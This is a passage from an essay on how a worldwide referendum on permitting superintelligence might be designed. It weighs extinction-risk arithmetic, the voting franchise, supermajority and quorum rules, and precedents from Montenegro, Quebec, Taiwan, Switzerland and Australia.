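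People also accept the risks of road travel partly because they benefit from it and the danger to each person is small. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10%. No government imposes a danger nearly that large on its whole population in peacetime.

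The best reply is that a no vote would also lead to deaths. About 62 million people die each year, or 0.75% of everyone alive. Suppose, very generously, that a safe superintelligence would prevent every death from the day it began work. Each year of delay would then have to cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points to save more of the people now alive than it lost. If ten years of research reduced the risk from 10% to 5%, waiting would lose 7.5% of humanity to save an expected 5%. If superintelligence would prevent only half of all deaths, waiting would lose about 3.7% and would be worthwhile.

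This calculation compares numbers of deaths and ignores their timing. Most people who die in a normal year are old, while extinction would also kill every child, so counting years of life would favour waiting more strongly. The calculation also leaves out everyone not yet born. Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives this less weight, describing extinction as a "shuffling up of deaths which were already going to happen". That is true of people alive now, but most of them would still much rather die in forty years than next year.

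Voters might accept the gamble. In the comments on Häggström's blog, one reader thought a 1% risk of extinction well worth a 99% chance of good lives lasting 1,000 years, and warned against assuming that voters would disagree. A dying person with that view has a real complaint against a majority that votes no, so a no vote needs a justification too. The complaint is weaker than that of someone who would die because of a yes vote, since a right to seek a cure does not usually include a right to endanger other people.

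### People who have no vote

About 2.4 billion people are under 18, and most of them would live with the result longer than the people who voted. In 1986 the demographer Paul Demeny suggested letting parents vote on their children's behalf in national elections. A world referendum could do the same, but parents and children may want different things. A parent with a fatal illness might gamble on AI finding a cure, while the child might prefer to wait.

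Held's idea that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it is called the all-affected principle. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) examines the arguments for and against it. *The All Affected Interests Principle* (Warren, 2017) traces its appeal to the intuition that people without a say are at the mercy of forces they can't control. A world referendum includes every country but excludes people who will be born later.

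In *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007), Goodin points out that we can't know whom a decision affects until we know what the decision is, and that depends on who votes. Goodin's solution is to apply the principle to everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which comes close to giving everybody a vote on everything. Since that is impractical, a group could instead limit itself to decisions that don't affect outsiders, or compensate the outsiders it harms. Neither alternative would help much with a decision about superintelligence, because it would inevitably affect future people, and nobody can compensate people who never come to exist.

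If future people could vote, they would far outnumber people alive today. Häggström cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that 10¹⁶ more people could live on Earth, which would make today's population less than one in a million of the electorate. Nobody knows how future people would vote, and the choice would affect which of them were born. Some might owe their existence to a superintelligence that cured diseases or prevented a war. Häggström considers such calculations unnecessary, because the danger to people already alive is reason enough for caution.

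Andrae suggests a more practical way to account for the missing voters, which is to ask whether a later generation could undo the decision. This is a little like letting children and the unborn take part in an imaginary vote on it. If we leave them able to choose, we don't have to guess what they would want. Reversibility is therefore a partial substitute for their votes, and its absence counts against a yes vote that would leave them no choice.

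A vote limited to humans would also exclude animals and AI systems. Animals can suffer, and a superintelligence could end factory farming or expand it enormously, but animals can't vote. Some future AI systems might have interests as well. Giving each of them a vote would invite large-scale fraud, since a company could run a billion copies of the same system before polling day. Concern for these interests may still influence the decision through the people who build AI. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a commentary strongly critical of the industry, argues that many AI developers lean towards utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total wellbeing, and that some might risk human extinction for a future full of happy AIs. If so, those developers would be giving the interests of AIs a weight that the rest of humanity had never agreed to.

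Somebody has to decide who may vote, and a vote can't settle that. Before holding a vote on whether 16-year-olds should take part, the organisers must decide whether 16-year-olds may vote on that question, and so on without end. Robert Dahl complained in 1970 that the great philosophers of democracy had almost completely neglected the question of who makes up "the people". In 1983 Frederick Whelan called this question the boundary problem and argued that democratic procedures can't solve it.

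The problem could easily decide a close referendum. In the earlier example, yes led by 26.4 million out of 3.3 billion votes. If 16- and 17-year-olds could also vote, at the same 60% turnout they would cast about 160 million more votes, and the result would flip if just over 58% of them voted no. Setting the voting age at 18 would then have decided humanity's future, even though no majority had chosen that age.

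### Does a yes need more authority than a no?

May's neutrality condition requires the same rule for both answers, and there is a good case for keeping it because a no would also require action. Governments would have to inspect data centres and punish people for work that many of those people consider vital to medicine. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues for a ban that might last decades. It acknowledges that the ban would give up useful AI capabilities and could open some paths to authoritarian rule, though it argues that the world's present course opens more. The ban might also continue after the reasons for it had gone if the inspectors and their governments came to like the power it gave them.

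A neutral rule also spares the organisers from deciding what counts as the status quo, which each campaign would define to its own advantage. Developers would point to existing law, because most countries do not currently forbid anyone to try to build superintelligence, while their opponents would point to the fact that no superintelligence exists.

The case for treating the answers differently is that voters can learn from waiting. Suppose superintelligence is safe with probability q. If it is safe, building it brings a benefit B, and if not, a loss L. Suppose too that a delay would reveal which is true but would sacrifice a fraction d of the benefit. Waiting is then better when

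(1 − q) × L > d × q × B

If AI has a 90% chance of being safe and a delay loses 5% of the benefit, waiting is better whenever the harm from unsafe AI would be more than 0.45 times the benefit. Extinction would surely be that bad. But a permanent no would lose the whole benefit, so the harm would have to be more than nine times the benefit. Some people would still say that extinction is that bad, but this would be harder to argue. The asymmetry therefore depends on whether the years of delay produce better evidence and whether people can really lift the ban afterwards.

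The rules have to allow for majorities that make mistakes, and a mistaken yes is harder to correct than a mistaken no. This answers an advocate of neutrality who accepts the argument so far but expects sensible voters to vote no without help from the rules. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct* (2026) interprets the precautionary principle similarly. On its reading, the principle does not forbid developing human-level AI, but it requires developers to show that the risks are manageable rather than requiring opponents to show that they are not.

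A bare majority seems enough for a temporary ban, because a later majority could lift it. It is much weaker authority for an irreversible decision to build superintelligence, which could kill the nearly half of voters who opposed it and billions of people who had no vote. A permanent ban would also need more than a bare majority, because it too would take the choice away from later generations.

Repeated votes make the imbalance worse. If the world votes on permission every five years, opponents have to win every time, while supporters have to win only once. If yes had a 20% chance of winning each vote, independently of the others, it would have an 89% chance of winning at least one of ten. Opinion carries over from one vote to the next, so the real figure would probably be lower, but repeated votes would still favour supporters. Organisers could reduce this advantage by allowing fewer votes,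 though that would also make a mistaken no harder to correct.

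## Would a higher threshold or a second majority solve the problem?

A higher threshold would make a mistaken yes less likely, even if the world kept voting on the same question. If a two-thirds rule cut the chance of a yes in each vote from 20% to 2%, the chance of at least one yes in ten independent votes would fall from 89% to 18%. But any rule that makes a yes harder to reach also lets a minority block a proposal, and under some rules that minority could be tiny.

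### What a higher threshold costs

The American economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock set out the trade-off in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), and Econlib reproduces the relevant chapter as *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*. They imagine a person choosing a voting rule before knowing what proposals will come up. The person expects two kinds of cost, and both depend on the share of the group that must agree.

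External costs, E, are the harm from decisions that other people make against the person's wishes. They fall as k rises and reach zero at unanimity, because nobody has to accept a decision they could have vetoed. Decision-making costs, D, are the time and effort of reaching agreement, along with the value of agreements that never happen. They rise with k, and very steeply near unanimity, where every holdout can demand a high price. The best rule minimises

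total cost = E(k) + D(k)

The person should therefore keep raising the threshold until one more percentage point would add as much to D as it subtracts from E. When a decision could do severe damage, such as taking away people's property, E stays high until almost everyone has to agree, so the best threshold is high. Buchanan and Tullock saw nothing special about a simple majority and thought 51% was hardly better than 49%.

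*The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority* (2026) points out that the theory assumes a total-cost curve with a single low point in the middle. If the curve has a different shape, unanimity could have the lowest total cost, or two quite different thresholds could be equally good.

In a world referendum, nobody can bargain with 5.9 billion voters, so most of D would be the loss from good proposals that fail. Unanimity is impossible in practice, because if even one voter in a million marked the wrong box by accident, 4 billion ballots would include thousands of mistaken no votes.

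Buchanan and Tullock also assume that people don't know which side they will be on. That is reasonable for a constitution that will govern thousands of decisions, but a referendum on superintelligence has only one question, and both campaigns would have polls. A campaign expecting 60% of the vote would argue for a threshold of 55%, and its opponents would argue for two thirds.

Jean-Jacques Rousseau proposed two simpler rules in the "Voting" chapter of *The Social Contract* (1762; Standard Ebooks edition). More serious questions should require a majority closer to unanimity, while more urgent ones can be decided by a smaller majority. If people must decide at once, a one-vote lead is enough.

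Rousseau's rules conflict on superintelligence, because grave questions call for a larger majority and urgent ones for a smaller majority, and many people think this grave question is also urgent. The rules work better if a ban and a permission have different thresholds. A temporary ban may be urgent, so a bare majority would be enough. Permission is graver and can usually wait, so it would need a larger majority.

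### Voting when people can wait

A formal model of irreversible decisions also favours a supermajority. In *The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules*, Messner and Polborn (2012) consider a project that would affect everyone over two periods. In each period, every voter has an even chance of being a winner, who gains 1 − c, or a loser, who loses c, so a lower c means a better project. Voters know whether they would win or lose in the first period, but not in the second. If they approve the project at once, they cannot undo it. Otherwise they wait, learn whether they would win or lose in the second period, and vote again under the same threshold.

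Without a second vote, a simple majority would be the best rule on average, assuming that all values of c between 0 and 1 are equally likely. With a second vote, the best threshold lies between 7/11 (about 64%) and two thirds, and simple majority becomes the worst rule, worse even than unanimity.

Surprisingly, a higher threshold can lead people to approve a good project sooner. The table shows two cases with a very large electorate. In the second period, close to half the voters will be winners, so the project has about an even chance of passing under simple majority and almost none under a two-thirds rule.

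| | Good project (c = 0.2), as a current loser sees it | Bad project (c = 0.8), as a current winner sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Approve now | −0.2 now, +0.3 expected later: total +0.1 | +0.2 now, −0.3 expected later: total −0.1 |
| Wait, simple majority | Half a chance of +0.3: +0.15 | Half a chance of −0.3: −0.15 |
| Wait, two-thirds rule | About 0 | About 0 |
| Best vote under simple majority | Wait | Approve |
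| Best vote under two-thirds rule | Approve | Wait |

Under simple majority, the current loser turns down a good project in the hope of getting it at a better time. The current winner approves a bad one, despite expecting to lose from it overall, because if it is rejected there is a real risk that it will pass later, without the early gain. The two-thirds rule corrects both mistakes by making a rejected project harder to pass later, so the loser can't count on a second chance and the winner can safely wait.

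In a vote on superintelligence, a high threshold could therefore cause the haste it was meant to prevent. Someone who thinks superintelligence is probably worth building, but would like five more years of safety research first, might vote yes immediately if they thought a two-thirds majority was unlikely to form again. Campaigners for a yes vote could also tell voters that the chance might not return.

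The main result holds under some changes to the assumptions. Messner and Polborn find that the best threshold stays between 7/11 and three quarters even if voters have up to a 50% chance of being able to reverse the project. But the best threshold moves back towards a simple majority if people already know how the project will affect them later. A simple majority would be best if c were exactly 0.25 for every project.

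The model fits extinction poorly. It treats each person's luck as independent, whereas an uncontrolled superintelligence could harm everybody at once, and it limits each person's loss to 1 per period. It gives a good reason to require some supermajority when a choice is permanent and voters can learn something by waiting, but it doesn't show that two thirds is the right threshold for a decision that could kill them.

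### The case against supermajorities

The American political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg thinks supermajority rules should be rare. In *Counting the Many*, she argues that a democracy should presume that its citizens' judgments have equal merit, and that a supermajority rule breaks this presumption. With a two-thirds threshold, one no vote offsets two yes votes. The rule also favours the status quo and gives a minority a veto, which the powerful can use as easily as the vulnerable. In the US Senate, opponents of civil rights laws protected segregation by using the filibuster, a delaying tactic that takes a supermajority to end.

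Her examples include a 2005 vote in British Columbia. A citizens' assembly of about 160 people had spent most of a year designing a new electoral system, and the government required 60% of the vote and a majority in 60% of the districts to pass it. The plan won a majority in 77 of 79 districts but only 57.7% of the vote, so it failed. When the province voted on the same system again in 2009, support fell to 39%. The threshold may have blocked a plan whose support was only temporary, or the first defeat may have weakened the campaign.

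Schwartzberg does allow exceptions, such as criminal juries, where a bias towards acquittal is deliberate. In an interview with CMC Forum, she said supermajority rules had surely blocked constitutional amendments she would have hated as well as some she would have welcomed. She would rather slow down important decisions in other ways, for instance by requiring two majority votes some time apart. The law professor Eric Posner, in *Melissa Schwartzberg’s Counting the Many*, replies that this also favours the status quo, so she accepts the bias after all. He is right, but her method has an advantage for a decision about AI, because two votes five years apart would give everyone's ballot the same weight, and voters would know more the second time.

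### Which outcome is the default?

A supermajority rule favours whatever outcome applies when a vote fails, and in a vote on superintelligence the organisers would have to choose that outcome. If the threshold is two thirds, and 60% of voters want a ban while 40% want to allow development, neither side reaches the threshold and the outcome the organisers chose applies.

| Question | Yes vote | Result | What happens next |
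|---|---|---|---|
| "Should the building of superintelligence be permitted?" | 40% | Fails | Nobody may build it, if a failed vote means prohibition |
| "Should the building of superintelligence be banned?" | 60% | Fails | Companies carry on |

When support for a ban is between one third and two thirds, the same people with the same opinions get opposite results depending on which option is the default. Whoever chooses the default therefore decides the outcome in that range, which covers most of the results a seriously contested vote could produce.

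The status quo is usually stable. If British Columbia keeps its old electoral system for another four years, voters can still replace it afterwards. But in AI the status quo is a race to build more capable systems, so a great deal will change even if the law doesn't. If a ban needed two thirds of the vote, just over a third of voters could keep the race going until it produced something nobody could reverse. The usual defence of supermajorities, that they guard against rash and permanent changes, would then be an argument against requiring one for a ban.

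The organisers could instead require a simple majority for a temporary ban and two thirds for permission. A ban would last, say, five years and would lapse unless a majority renewed it. Schwartzberg's objection still applies, because the votes of people who favour building would count for less. Developers would call the rules rigged, and they would be partly right. The rules could be justified only if wrongly permitting building would be much harder to correct than wrongly banning it.

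Even then, if nobody enforces a no, the real default is that building continues, whatever the ballot paper said.

### Montenegro set the number before the vote

In 2006 Montenegro voted on whether to leave its union with Serbia. The government wanted independence, the main opposition parties did not, and the two sides could not agree on the rules. The European Union sent a Slovak diplomat, Miroslav Lajčák, to broker a deal. Independence would need 55% of the valid votes and a turnout of at least half of registered voters.

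OSCE/ODIHR's *Republic of Montenegro Referendum on State-Status* (2006), the international observers' report, gives the result as 230,711 votes for independence and 184,954 against, or 55.5% in favour, on a turnout of 86.5%. Independence led by almost 46,000 votes but cleared the 55% threshold by only about 2,100.

The observers thought the 55% rule had discouraged a boycott, because it gave the opponents of independence a real chance of winning. The theories above leave out this benefit: a threshold can persuade the weaker side to take part, which makes it harder for that side to call the vote illegitimate afterwards. The losers in Montenegro still tried, filing some 210 complaints, mostly about the voter roll. Their members of parliament also stayed away when parliament recognised the result, but Montenegro became independent peacefully.

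The threshold also moved the argument about accuracy from 50% to 55%. Small errors could not have changed a 55.5% result under a simple majority rule, but under the 55% rule a few thousand wrong entries on the roll could have mattered. Serbia's government had earlier submitted a list of more than 260,000 Montenegrin citizens living in Serbia who it thought should vote. The Venice Commission's *Opinion on the compatibility of the existing legislation in Montenegro* (2005) advised against adding them so late. In a world vote with a two-thirds rule, cheats and auditors would both focus on whether the result reached 66.7%.

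The commission also had doubts about a rule like 55% of votes cast, because a small part of the electorate could then approve a fundamental change if turnout was low. It preferred to require support from a set share of the whole electorate. Montenegro's yes votes came to 47.6% of registered voters, so independence would have failed if it had needed half of them. In a world vote, if 4 billion of 5.9 billion adults took part, two thirds of the votes would represent only 45% of adults. Reaching half of all adults would take nearly 74% of the votes.

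### Canada left the number until afterwards

In 1995 voters in Quebec rejected a proposal for sovereignty by 50.6% to 49.4%. The question was long and referred to a partnership offer to Canada and an agreement between political parties, so people argued about what a yes vote would have meant. In 1998 Canada's Supreme Court ruled that Quebec had no right to leave on its own authority, but that a clear majority on a clear question would oblige the rest of Canada to negotiate.

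The judges declined to say what share of the vote would count as a clear majority. According to the Venice Commission's summary of the ruling, they treated this as a qualitative question that politicians would have to settle in the circumstances of the time. Canada's parliament passed the Clarity Act in 2000, which lets the House of Commons decide after a vote whether the majority was clear enough. Quebec's legislature replied with its own law, under which half the votes plus one is enough.

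The ruling's requirement of a clear question would suit a world referendum very well, but its requirement of a clear majority would be dangerous, because there is no world parliament to settle disputes over what counts as clear. If yes won 56%, governments that wanted superintelligence would call the majority clear and the others would not. Montenegro's 55% threshold was arbitrary, but both sides had accepted it before they knew which side it would help.

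### Why turnout quorums fail

Opponents of a proposal can exploit a turnout quorum by staying at home. This tactic worked in Taiwan on 22 March 2008, in two referendums on applying to join the United Nations, one proposed by each main party. The first proposed applying under the name "Taiwan" and won 94% of valid votes. The second allowed a more flexible choice of name and won 87%. Both failed because turnout was about 36% and the law required 50%.

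Apathy can't explain this, because 76% of voters turned out for the presidential election held the same day, and millions of them declined the referendum papers. The Kuomintang, the party behind the second question, had encouraged its supporters to boycott the first and said it would understand if they boycotted both. Such a boycott also damages the secret ballot, because reporters could see which politicians refused which papers, and neighbours or employers could watch other voters in the same way.

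Taiwan has since replaced this rule with its approval quorum of a quarter of registered voters. Both of the 2008 proposals would have passed under it, with yes votes from 32% and 29% of registered voters. But a proposal that most voters support can still fail when turnout is low. In August 2025 a proposal to restart a nuclear power station won 74% of the valid votes but failed because its 4.3 million yes votes were just under 22% of the electorate, according to World Nuclear News' *Taiwan's pro-nuclear vote fails to hit turnout threshold*.

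The Venice Commission's 2022 code for the Council of Europe illustrates the problem with a 50% turnout quorum by describing an electorate in which 48% support a proposal, 5% oppose it and 47% don't intend to vote. The opponents would lose heavily if they voted but win if they stayed at home, because turnout would fall to 48%. The code also warns that a quorum tempts officials to falsify turnout. It accepts an approval quorum or a qualified majority for fundamental constitutional questions, but only in exceptional cases. In its 2005 opinion on Montenegro, the commission had defended the 50% turnout rule, partly because dropping it just before a vote on independence would have weakened the result. The later advice is better for a world referendum because there would be no existing rule to preserve.

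Suppose a world referendum had a 50% quorum and turnout would otherwise match India's 66%. Opponents making up just over 16% of the electorate could void the result by not voting, so a proposal with 75% support among likely voters could fail. Governments that can order their citizens to vote could easily meet the quorum, and Facebook's 30% rule shows that whoever sets a quorum can set it too high to reach.

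### A majority of countries as well as people

Without protection for smaller countries, a few large ones could dominate a world vote. The seven most populous (India, China, the United States, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil) have just over half of the world's people. Federations have long dealt with this problem by requiring a majority of their member states as well as a majority of voters.

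In Switzerland, a constitutional amendment needs a majority of voters and a majority of the cantons. Six of the 26 cantons count as half a vote each, so there are 23 cantonal votes. In November 2020, a proposal to make Swiss companies answer for human rights and environmental abuses abroad won 50.7% of the vote but only eight and a half cantons, so it failed. Only about ten proposals since 1848 have won a majority of voters but failed to win a majority of the cantons.

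Australia's rule, which requires a national majority and majorities in at least four of the six states, is reputed to be harder to meet. Voters have approved only eight of 45 proposed amendments. But 32 of the 37 failed proposals also lost the national vote, and only five failed solely because they didn't win enough states. In 1977, for example, 62% of voters supported holding elections for both houses of parliament on the same day, but the proposal failed because three states rejected it. The double majority is therefore not the main reason amendments fail in Australia, though it may have deterred governments from proposing others.

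Both countries have small units, but these vary far less in population than the UN's 193 members. India has roughly 150,000 times as many people as Tuvalu. A majority of members is 97, so 97 countries voting no could block a proposal. The 97 least populous have about 285 million people in total, according to UN estimates.

| Rule | Smallest group that can block | Its share of the population |
|---|---|---|
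| Australia: four of six states | Western Australia, South Australia and Tasmania | 20% |
| Switzerland: 12 of 23 cantonal votes | The smaller cantons | 18% |
| World: 97 of 193 countries | The 97 least populous | 3.4% |
| World: two thirds of countries (129) | The 65 least populous | 0.9% |

The true minority could be smaller still, since a country votes no if just over half its voters do. If turnout and the share of adults were the same everywhere, about 1.7% of the world's voters could defeat the other 98.3%. In a referendum with 4 billion votes, that is fewer than 70 million people. This would require an improbable pattern of opinion, with small countries almost evenly split and large ones unanimous. A more realistic danger is that someone buys the result. Tuvalu has fewer than 10,000 people, and an AI company or a large government could offer every household there a fortune at negligible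 expense to itself.

Requiring a majority of countries as well as a majority of people would protect against some of the abuses possible when votes are only added up worldwide. A government that reported 1.08 billion invented yes votes would still add only one of 193 countries to the yes side. Small countries couldn't pass a proposal by themselves either, because they don't contain a majority of people. But about half of the world's countries are autocracies, so their rulers could supply most of the countries needed to block a proposal without persuading any voters.

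The organisers could limit the veto by counting it only if the countries voting no contained at least a tenth of the world's population. A coalition of the smallest countries would need well over 100 members to reach that level, unless it also included a very populous country such as India. The Council of Europe accepts double majorities in federal and regional states, where the units have already agreed to live under one constitution. The world's countries have no such agreement. Many would probably refuse to join a vote that gave them no veto, while the largest would object to one that gave Tuvalu the same veto as India.
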